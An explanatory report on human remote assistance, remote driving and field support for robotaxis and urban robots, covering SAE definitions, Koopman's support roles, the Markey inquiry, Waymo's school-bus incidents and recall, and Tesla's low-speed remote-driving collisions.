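# Human and AI Support for Autonomous Vehicles and Robots in Cities

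## Why do autonomous vehicles in cities need support, and what kinds are there?

Autonomous vehicles drive themselves for all or part of a journey. In cities they include driverless taxis (robotaxis), delivery robots on the pavement and, in war, military uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs). They rarely work without support. People in distant offices answer questions about what a robotaxi's cameras show, company crews drive out to collect stranded cars, and soldiers escort UGVs. In 2026 the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven developers and reported that driverless-car companies still rely on remote workers to get their cars through difficult situations.

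A typical difficulty is a construction site where workers have placed traffic cones in an unusual pattern, which may close the lane ahead or only mark its edge. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, uses this example in *Fleet response* (2024), which describes its support staff. The car's software sends a question, and a person looks through the car's cameras and confirms which lane the cones close. The worker who placed the cones could also answer the question, a drone overhead could show where the open lane leads, or a company employee could come out and drive the car.

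In 2021, a Waymo van needed both remote and roadside help on a road where workers had coned off the right lane. According to 4brad's *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, the cones made the closure clear only at intersections. Elsewhere, a driver saw two lanes with an occasional cone on the line between them. The van's software requested help from a remote specialist, who gave wrong instructions. The van then backed up and blocked the lane, Autoblog (2021) reported. Later it drove off just as the company's roadside helper arrived, then stopped again. The helper got into the driver's seat and drove the rest of the trip.

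### What the vehicle has to manage by itself

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from J3016, a standard by the engineers' association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which carries the 2021 text that SAE issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

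An ADS normally has an operational design domain (ODD), the places and conditions in which it is designed to work, such as a mapped city centre in any weather short of heavy snow. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. At Level 4, the level that driverless taxi companies claim for their vehicles, the system needs no such person within its ODD. If a part fails or conditions fall outside the ODD, the system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition on its own. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In the standard's example, a car in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help.

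Level 4 therefore requires a vehicle to be able to stop safely, but not to complete its trip. A robotaxi that stops at traffic cones and waits for advice still meets the definition, and the standard lists remote assistance as a normal part of running a fleet.

It also allows the vehicle to stop in its current path of travel. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN vehicle-regulation forum adopted international rules for driverless systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that likewise accepts a stop in the lane as one possible outcome. Stopping there can cause problems on a city street. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of such stops. In one, a robotaxi halted near a fatal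 shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car away.

### What makes built-up areas hard

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that researchers and practitioners agree current systems cannot handle every traffic situation that a human driver can. Cities produce many of the situations that only human drivers can handle, for several different reasons.

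One reason autonomous vehicles need support is that people can overrule traffic signs and signals. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, hold them in the middle of an intersection or send them down a lane that normally runs the other way. Human drivers follow these directions because they recognise the uniform, the flashing lights and the gesture, and can check by eye contact that the gesture was for them. Tandon and colleagues point out that developers train driving systems mainly on traffic that follows the usual rules, and that such scenes are rare in the data.

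Other rules are customs that don't come from any official. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, lists decisions that companies may pass to remote staff. Several depend on custom, such as who goes first when two cars reach a one-lane bridge together, or when a driver may cross into the opposing lane to get round an obstruction. Robotaxi users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) noticed that the cars did not flash their headlights in thanks or give the short warning hoot that local drivers use on blind bends. One participant avoided robotaxis in heavy traffic or among many pedestrians for fear of getting stuck.

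That fear has some basis. A robot that must keep a set distance from everyone may find that none of its predicted paths through a dense crowd is clear, and it then stops. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. They saw robots halt for no visible reason and the people around them halt too, with nobody knowing who should move. Pedestrians avoid this by adjusting to each other step by step and by treating a family or a group of friends as one unit to walk around, but the robots did neither well. An airport hall has no lanes or traffic lights, so the study bears most directly on delivery robots. However, Brown and colleagues also cite earlier video of self-driving cars in the same kind of stand-off, where the car appears to yield, then sets off just as the other driver does.

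These stops are more disruptive on narrow streets, where traffic has no room to pass. Tandon and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked access to part of the neighbourhood.

Buildings also interfere with positioning. A satellite receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal and multiplying by the speed of light. Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons*, separate two ways in which this goes wrong between tall buildings:

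- A wall blocks the direct signal and the receiver locks on to a reflection. The measured distance is then too long by roughly the length of the detour, so a reflection that travels 30 metres further adds about 30 metres.
- The direct signal and its reflections arrive together and blur into each other. The error can go in either direction, and it changes quickly as the vehicle moves.

Satellite-positioning receivers can use standard models to correct for errors from satellite clocks and the atmosphere, but no general model exists for the errors that nearby buildings cause. Engineers therefore add 3D maps, cameras and laser scanners (lidar) to work out which satellite signals are reliable. The same buildings can weaken the mobile-network signal that carries video to a remote helper, so the vehicle may misjudge its position at the same time as the helper's video degrades. Engineers call this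 a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or confuses many vehicles, or a vehicle and its support, at the same time.

In war, the vehicle also faces an opponent who wants it to fail. Fighters hide in the buildings that already block the view. They also jam the vehicle's signals by transmitting noise on the frequencies it uses, and a strong jammer can cut off both the video link and satellite positioning. A blocked lane is usually due to roadworks in peacetime, but in a battle someone may have blocked it to make the vehicle stop there.

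### Where the helper is

A helper aboard the vehicle can see, hear and feel what it is doing. During testing, the helper is usually a safety operator, who watches the vehicle from inside or beside it and can take over or stop it. Companies give passengers little to do. Waymo, for example, tells riders whose trip has stopped to stay belted in and not to touch the steering wheel or pedals.

Helpers alongside the vehicle include roadside crews, police officers and passers-by. Brown and colleagues cite a study from Tallinn in which pedestrians freed delivery robots from the snow without being hired to. An escort consists of people or machines that travel with a vehicle or watch over it to protect it, scout for it or free it. Escorts are mainly a military arrangement.

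Remote helpers depend on a data link, so they see events at the vehicle after a delay, called latency, and their commands take time to travel back. They also lose information that a driver in the vehicle would have, such as the direction of sounds, the bumps in the road and a decent view at night (Koopman, 2025, *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*).

Overhead support normally comes from a drone, which can see dangers hidden from a ground vehicle around a corner or relay radio signals over the rooftops. The drone usually has its own operator, and it adds a second link that can be jammed.

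### What the helper does

A support worker's location is a poor guide to what they do. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* has the most useful list of jobs, with six roles that can each be either on site or remote.

| Role | What the person does | Example in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Controls at least one continuous part of the driving, such as steering | Someone at a desk with a steering wheel drives a car along a public street |
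| Supervisor | Watches all the time and steps in without being asked | A person in a following car holds an emergency stop button |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a proposed manoeuvre | A remote worker says whether a traffic light is red or green |
| Responder | Works out what to do once the automation has no workable plan | A remote team plans a way out for a stuck robotaxi and talks to the police |
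| Standby | Waits, alert enough to take up another role in time | A gig worker nearby accepts a call to shut a door that a passenger left open |
| Maintainer | Charges, cleans, inspects, diagnoses and repairs | A technician reads a fault warning from afar and decides whether the car must end its trip |

The line between decider and responder is the least obvious. A decider chooses from a limited set of answers to a question. Once the question amounts to "what do I do now?", the person is responding to an incident and may need to improvise, call the fire brigade or find out whether somebody is lying under the car. Koopman thinks responders can matter more for safety than the other roles, since they come in only after something happens that the automation cannot handle. In the 2021 case, the remote specialist acted as a decider, or perhaps already as a responder. The roadside helper responded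 on the scene and then became the operator.

A vehicle's SAE level shows almost nothing about the support it receives. As Koopman notes, companies advertise a car as Level 4 even though people drive it manually in some tests, advise it remotely in routine operation and retrieve it when it breaks down.

Other schemes sort remote staff by what they send to the vehicle, whereas Koopman sorts them by what the job demands of them. Shi and colleagues find that most of the literature separates remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance, from remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Many authors add remote monitoring. Some recent work adds remote intervention, such as an order to stop or permission to set off again, and Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* has a similar list. A "remote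 assistant" in the usual sense is sometimes a decider and sometimes a responder in Koopman's terms. Koopman objects to the word "assistant" because it suggests that the person has no part in safety, a position the companies more or less maintain.

### Supervision and help on request

Koopman distinguishes a supervisor from a decider by who is supposed to notice the problem. A supervisor has to notice it and step in, whereas a decider provides help on request, so the automation has to notice the problem and send the request.

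Supervision takes far more labour than help on request. People who have watched a machine behave well for hours are also known to react slowly when it misbehaves. Help on request lets one person support many more vehicles at once, a number called the fan-out. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. About 70 of them are on duty for 3,000 cars, too few to watch the whole fleet continuously.

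The saving depends on the software detecting when it cannot handle a situation, which machine-learning systems are often bad at. According to Koopman, they can be over-confident about scenes unlike anything in their training data because they do not register those scenes as unfamiliar. Cars from two robotaxi companies have driven into freshly poured concrete whose markings did not look enough like the construction zones the software had learned. A remote assistant could have prevented this with one glance if the cars had requested help.

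A larger example followed in the spring of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator that covers 3,871 Waymo driving systems, describes thirteen cases in which cars entered freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed a lane. According to the filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries. Although these were freeways and not city streets, the recognition failures show a limit to the kind of support in Waymo's own example of the cones, where the software signals that it is uncertain and a person resolves the problem. A car that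 does not recognise a construction zone will not send that signal. The repair partly addresses this by making the cars slow down when there may be a construction zone.

The vehicle must detect the problem and then stay still until it gets an answer. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. It sent a crash alert to its operations centre, but its software had misjudged the collision, and the car began to pull over before anyone replied, dragging the trapped woman.

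Developers can lower the threshold at which a vehicle requests help, but this requires more staff and delays trips. Koopman warns against treating a low number of requests as a mark of quality, since that rewards a company for cars that carry on when they should request help. Developers can also add a runtime monitor, which is software that checks the driving system as it runs and raises an alarm or intervenes. The monitor helps only if it detects problems the driving system misses, and a monitor trained on the same data may well miss the same problems.

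Even a correct request for help can come too late. Koopman estimates that a person called into a chaotic scene might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 600 metres in 45 seconds. Help on request therefore suits a vehicle that has already slowed or stopped somewhere acceptable, but works poorly when danger is seconds away.

Sometimes a rider or someone outside the car notices a problem first. A rider can press a button in the car to reach Waymo's support staff, and a police officer or a bus driver stuck behind the car can call the company. If the car is empty, nobody inside can call for help, and the people outside must first find out whom to call.

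## How does a driverless car ask a person for help, and who decides?

At Waymo, the average request for remote assistance takes seconds. The companies say the car still makes every driving decision. Koopman and other critics say the remote assistant sometimes decides. An incident with a school bus in Austin, Texas, is a good test of these claims.

Waymo first described the exchange in 2024. Much of the other detail became public through an inquiry by Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Markey (2026) wrote to seven developers on 3 February: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Eleven of his 14 questions concerned the assistance itself, such as what staff may do, how often cars need them, where they work and how the company records each session. In the other three, he asked for details of any crash or near miss in which assistance had played a part, details of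 training, and copies of internal rules. His staff sent follow-up questions, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published a report on 31 March.

The companies vary in how much they disclose in their replies. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, withholds most operational details as proprietary. Waymo's letter describes the procedure in the most detail, though Waymo also withholds some answers. All the letters give the companies' own accounts of how assistance should work.

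### A request, step by step

A Waymo car sends a request when its software finds a scene ambiguous and more context might help, even if the software could confidently carry on alone. Waymo's letter describes this as a form of redundancy. The system then picks an available assistant who has passed the certification test for that type of request. The simplest requests are to check whether the car is empty or clean, and the more complex ones are to provide a path around an obstacle. A senior US-based group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

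At Motional, another robotaxi developer, staff step in when a car has stopped and does not set off again, according to the company's *Smart Choices*. A sensor may be blocked, or the only way forward may cross a lane divider, which the car's programming forbids. The kinds of problem change as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, the company told Markey. At Tesla, either the car or a rider can request help, and riders speak to the assistant over an audio link.

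Waymo's assistants see live video from the car's exterior cameras next to a 3D drawing of what the software has detected around it. They can also rewind the video to see what happened before they joined. Zoox's staff also get sound from the car and can see its planned next move. Motional's staff cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

The car's question limits how the assistant can answer. Some questions from Waymo's cars are about a single fact, such as which lane a row of cones closes. In harder cases, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a suggested path. Motional's cars usually work out several options first, and the assistant picks one or draws another. May Mobility's cars can propose moves outside their pre-approved driving behaviour, but they need an assistant's permission to make them.

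Assistants can also direct a car after a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in its lane. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

The car checks the assistant's answer against its own sensor data before acting on it. In a video Waymo cites, an assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. Motional says the sensor check is needed because a pedestrian can step off the kerb in the few seconds it takes to draw a path. If the path is no longer clear, the car and the assistant look for another.

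A Waymo car keeps running its driving software while it waits for a reply, and it can keep moving. If traffic clears or the view improves, it can proceed without an answer. Waymo writes that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant replies. The company does not disclose the total number of requests, so the number that people answer is unknown. Motional's cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly during a request, and if remote help fails, they stay where they are until a field crew arrives.

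After answering a request, a Waymo assistant returns to a general pool and takes the next one, which can come from any car. The company records every interaction and measures assistants on correctness and handling time. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses the relevant certification and has to retrain before returning to live work.

### The promise to ignore dangerous advice

The car's check of an answer before acting on it is important to the companies' safety case because it implies that a bad answer can do little harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that every company said its system would ignore dangerous advice. In their letters, however, some companies promise this more firmly than others.

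| Company | What an assistant can send | What the letter promises about unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Approval of a proposed move, or a suggested one | The system can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approval of a plan, or a different path | The car will not proceed if it detects a risk, such as an object in the path |
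| Nuro | Limited, structured input | The system overrides input that could create a risk |
| Tesla | Advice, a changed path, short nudges forwards or backwards, a reboot, a new destination and, as a last resort, low-speed driving | Limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the vehicle |
| Waymo | Facts, lane closures, a lane to use, a path | The system can reject suggestions and refuses unsafe paths |
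| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, or a suggested path | The car does not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a risk |

Zoox makes the broadest promise, that its cars never act on guidance that conflicts with reality. To keep that promise, a car would have to know the truth already, and then it would seldom need to ask for help. Waymo's promise is more careful, and its most definite part covers only paths. Tesla's letter describes limits on what staff can do but includes no assurance that the car would disregard bad advice. Markey's office may have obtained that assurance in its follow-up correspondence.

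The letters also provided little evidence that the promises hold. Markey had asked for every crash or near miss to which assistance contributed. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, Tesla skipped the question, and Zoox referred to the crash reports it files with regulators. The rest of the evidence comes from the few incidents that have become public in other ways.

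### The school bus in Austin

The best documented case happened on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up pupils at about 7:55 a.m. on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, signs that swing out from the side of the bus, were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to remain stopped.

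An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook it on the right and passed the bus. An assistant in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

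Several errors contributed to this incident. The software had correctly stopped the car but could not tell whether the signals were active, even in daylight and clear weather. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report, states that the software asked its question because other vehicles were passing the bus. The NTSB's own text gives only the order of events. If Reuters is right, the software doubted its correct decision to stop partly because other drivers were passing the bus illegally.

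The assistant then gave a wrong answer to a question that most drivers could answer at a glance. The NTSB has not explained why. The assistant may have misread the picture, had a poor view of the bus or answered too quickly. The wording may also have contributed, since it combined two questions. A "No" could mean that this was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and neither was true.

Finally, the car acted on the answer while the stop arms were still out in front of it. The wrong "No" sent it past a bus that children were boarding, when a wrong "Yes" would only have briefly delayed an empty car. Designers could require more evidence, such as a second opinion, before the car acts on the riskier answer. The NTSB has not reported whether Waymo's system had such a safeguard, but if it did, the safeguard did not stop the car from passing the bus.

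A slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence probably doesn't explain the error, though Markey's office asked about both. The bus was standing still with its stop arms out for the whole exchange, so a picture delayed by a fraction of a second would have shown the same scene. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this one was in Michigan, so bringing all remote assistance back to the United States would not have prevented the error.

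In Austin, the car followed wrong advice, which breaks the companies' promise if it means that a car will reject wrong advice in general. The case hardly tests the narrower promise that a car will not drive into somebody on an assistant's advice, since no child stepped in front of the car. A car might keep only the narrower promise because its sensors can detect a cyclist in a proposed path whatever the assistant thinks. But the Austin car asked about the bus because it was unsure of the answer, so it had little basis for overruling the reply.

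In an earlier case in San Francisco, an assistant told a Waymo car that a red traffic light was green, and the car entered the intersection. According to Koopman, this led to a mishap with a crossing vehicle that had right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. As in the later case, the assistant supplied a fact about a signal, but this time the car's own checks did not prevent the mishap.

### The recall and the doubts about the remedy

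Waymo had already recalled its software for passing school buses before the Austin incident. The regulator NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) describes the case that led to the investigation, in which a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus, close to where pupils were getting off.

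Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes a software fault that did not involve a human answer. Waymo's cars are designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

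In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove past its stop arm. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued after the update. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its twentieth citation of the school year by 1 December. The district had asked Waymo on 20 November to stop operating while pupils were boarding and leaving buses, and said the company refused. Waymo responded to the federal investigation by citing its overall record, claiming a fivefold reduction in injury-related crashes compared with human drivers. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally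 Pass School Buses*.

A fleet can have a good overall record but a poor one around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations is perhaps ten times that of human drivers, though this is a back-of-the-envelope figure and should not carry much weight. Koopman's more useful point is that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

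The November update stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over waiting for the school bus. That change would not help a car that waits properly, asks a question and gets a wrong answer, so it could not have prevented what happened on 12 January if the assistant's answer was the cause. The update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo does not specify.

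In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, which could show how many were due to software and how many to people. Waymo has those records but declined to give Markey incident-level logs.

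Waymo responded to news of the query by saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the period includes the summer holidays and a car is cited only if somebody catches it. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, which Koopman considers the main reason most of the reports came from there. The Atlanta reports depended on people who happened to be watching.

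The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in early 2026, so it may not appear until 2027 or 2028. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but an NHTSA investigation can lead to a mandatory recall.

### Is the assistant driving?

The companies base their position on J3016, which defines remote assistance as information or advice. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group affiliated with SAE, published guidance on remote assistance in 2023. As Interiano summarises it, a remote assistant may inform or advise the ADS but cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the driving task. The ADS is responsible for the manoeuvre and alone decides how to carry out a suggestion safely.

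The industry played a large part in writing this guidance. Aurora says it led the effort to write the definitions. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against the guidance, including a visit of several days to an assistance centre. Waymo reports that the audit confirmed its practices follow the guidance. The audit also assessed whether the work was remote assistance rather than remote driving. An audit of this kind can show that Waymo meets the AVSC's definition without showing that the definition draws the line between assistance and driving in the right place.

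The companies also argue that if a remote assistant stops responding, the car can still steer, brake and look for a place to stop, whereas a car driven remotely has no driver if the person driving it stops responding. The newsletter Changing Lanes defends remote assistance by comparing it to phoning a friend on a quiz show, because the ADS gets information from a trusted source but remains responsible for how it uses that information. Waymo rejects Markey's comparison of assistants with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while an assistant sees a car for a few seconds.

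Koopman argues in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants* that a person who decides whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, or whether a light is red, performs part of the driving task even without steering. Koopman strongly disagrees with the AVSC guidance on this point, but does not claim that anyone is steering robotaxis from overseas with a joystick. Markey argues more mildly that directly operating a vehicle can be hard to distinguish in practice from giving its software specific directives.

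Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that its vehicle is always in charge of the driving task and that an assistant's guidance is just one additional input. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. An accelerator pedal is also just one input, since for decades a car's computer has combined its signal with many others before setting the power at the wheels, yet the person pressing the pedal is still considered to be driving.

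The comparison with the pedal is a little unfair to Waymo, because its car requests help and checks whether the answer makes sense, while an ordinary car simply responds to the pedal. But J3016 gives Koopman some support on what counts as driving, since it includes watching the road in the driving task. That includes recognising that a school bus has its stop arms out, and on 12 January the car's response followed the assistant's answer.

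Koopman also suggests, less persuasively, that a Waymo car drops to SAE Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help, then returns to Level 4. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver has to supervise it constantly. A Waymo assistant who answers one question and moves on to another car is not supervising the first one, and could not stop it if a child ran out. Calling this Level 2 would give the assistant a duty they have no means of carrying out. Koopman's term "decider" fits the assistant in Novi much better.

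The argument over names would matter less if it were clear who is accountable for a mistake. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman considers this the real issue, because if the assistant only advises and the car decides, a company may be able to arrange things so that no person or firm is accountable for the harm. A car can't be sued or lose its licence. Koopman doesn't want the blame to fall on individual assistants either, whom one of the earlier essays describes as semi-disposable and who may live outside the jurisdiction where the crash happened. Waymo decertifies an assistant after a mistake, which deals with the person who gave the wrong answer but not with a question that was easy to misread or software that accepted the reply.

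## When should a person drive the vehicle from a distance?

Remote driving makes most sense for moving a stopped vehicle a short distance at very low speed, when leaving it there would be worse. Of the seven developers that Markey questioned, only Tesla lets its remote staff steer, brake and accelerate in service. By October 2026, Tesla had reported five collisions that happened while remote staff were driving. In all five, the car was travelling below 10 mph and hit only stationary objects.

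J3016 defines remote driving broadly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) points out that the definition covers part or all of the driving task, as long as the person performs it in real time, and doesn't require the vehicle to have an ADS. A company can therefore remotely drive a car that cannot drive itself at all.

### The loop from camera to brakes

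The car's cameras capture an image, and a computer in the car encodes it, compressing it so that a mobile connection can carry it. The network takes the data to the driver's desk, where another computer decodes it and a screen displays it. The driver notices something, decides what to do and moves the steering wheel or a pedal. That command travels back over the network to the car's computer, which passes it to the actuators, the devices that turn the wheels and apply the brakes. The driver sees the effect only after new images reach the screen.

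Each step in sending video to a remote driver adds delay. A camera that takes 15 images a second takes one every 67 milliseconds (ms). Encoding, decoding and displaying the images take more time, and data can queue on a busy network. A published delay figure may leave out several of these steps. For example, in *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) report a delay of at most 25 ms for the video transmitter in their experiment, but they did not measure the total delay, which also included the software and the display.

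Delay affects steering as well as braking. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further, then have to steer back when the video shows the vehicle turning too far.

Cameras and screens also lose information. Ordinary video is flat, so it is hard to judge the distance to an obstacle. Kuczma and colleagues add that images distort near their edges, that pictures from several cameras may not join up properly, and that darkness and glare make all of this worse.

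Remote drivers usually get no physical sensation from the vehicle, so they can notice a slope or a kerb against a tyre only if the cameras show it.

### How far a car travels before it responds

Suppose the picture takes 250 ms to reach the driver, the driver takes 1 second to react, and the command takes another 250 ms to reach the brakes. The car then travels at its original speed for 1.5 seconds before it begins to slow down. At 25 mph (11.2 metres a second), it covers about 17 metres in that time.

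| Speed | Distance in 1.5 seconds | Part due to the two 250 ms delays | Braking distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 17 m | 5.6 m | 9 m |
| 10 mph | 7 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 2 mph | 1.3 m | 0.4 m | Less than 0.1 m |

The last column assumes firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared. The 1-second reaction time is also assumed, not measured in remote drivers. Someone who expects a hazard may react faster, but someone who has just connected to the car may need much longer. With a 2-second reaction, the car would cover 28 metres at 25 mph before it began to brake.

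A driver in the car would also need time to react, so the delay in the link accounts for only a third of the 17 metres. But that third is 5.6 metres, which is longer than most cars. The remote driver also sees the car farther back than it really is, by almost 3 metres at 25 mph when the image is 250 ms old.

Companies set low speed caps because a slower car travels less far before braking and makes any collision much gentler. Cutting the speed from 25 mph to 2 mph cuts the distance travelled before braking by more than 90%. A car at 10 mph carries 25 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 2 mph.

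A low speed cap helps less in a tight space. A car that travels 1.3 metres before it responds to the remote driver can still hit something half a metre away, so the driver has to judge the gap correctly before setting off.

### What the companies told Markey about latency

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked all seven developers for average and worst-case latency. Few gave both, and these are the one-way figures it published:

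| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Withheld | Withheld |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | None published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None published |
| Tesla | Withheld | Withheld |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for overseas staff | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms |

Motional's two figures probably differ because video is much larger than a command and takes longer to encode and send. Waymo's average delay for its staff in the Philippines matches the 250 ms in the worked example, but those staff do not drive the cars.

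All the published latency figures are for remote assistance. Tesla, the only company with remote drivers, gave no figure, so none is public for remote driving, where latency matters most. The office cites 2019 research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

Individual delays can also be long even when the average is low. Assuming the same 1-second reaction, a remotely driven car at 25 mph would travel 22 metres before it began to brake if May Mobility's worst case of 500 ms applied in both directions. By then, the command to brake may be useless. But May Mobility's staff only give advice, and a late answer to a question about a lane closure is usually still correct.

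### Tesla's remote drivers

According to Tesla's letter to Markey, staff may take control of a car only after exhausting every other option. The car must be travelling at 2 mph or less when they take over, and the system then caps their speed at 10 mph. Another passage is stricter and allows direct control to begin only when the car is stationary. Tesla says the purpose is to move a car out of a compromising position without waiting for emergency services or a company employee to reach it.

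The first two collisions became public in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes both and a third. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises Electrek's later count, which added two collisions from August.

| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
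|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety operator asked for help with navigation. The remote driver went straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car was stuck on a dead-end residential road. It went onto a grassy slope during the recovery and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
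| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The remote driver moved it forward into the SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The remote driver was taking the car through an alley, between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster | 1 mph |

The January collision only scraped a wing and a tyre, according to Tesla's report in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*. The only known injury was in July 2025, when the safety operator in the car had minor injuries and did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

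The two fastest collisions happened within the 10 mph cap. With the delays in the worked example, a car at 9 mph travels 6 metres before it responds, so delay may have contributed to both. But delay does not explain why someone drove towards a fence or a barricade. The drivers may have misjudged the distance, missed the object on the screen or misunderstood where the car was pointing. The published descriptions are too short to show which.

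In the three slower cases, the drivers were working in tight or uneven spaces, where poor depth perception and blind spots probably mattered more than delay. At 0.4 mph, a car moves only about 27 centimetres in 1.5 seconds. The gap to a parked SUV could be smaller than that, but a driver who could see the gap clearly would have had time to stop and check. In Houston, a person in the driver's seat might also have missed the stump, but would have felt the car leave the road.

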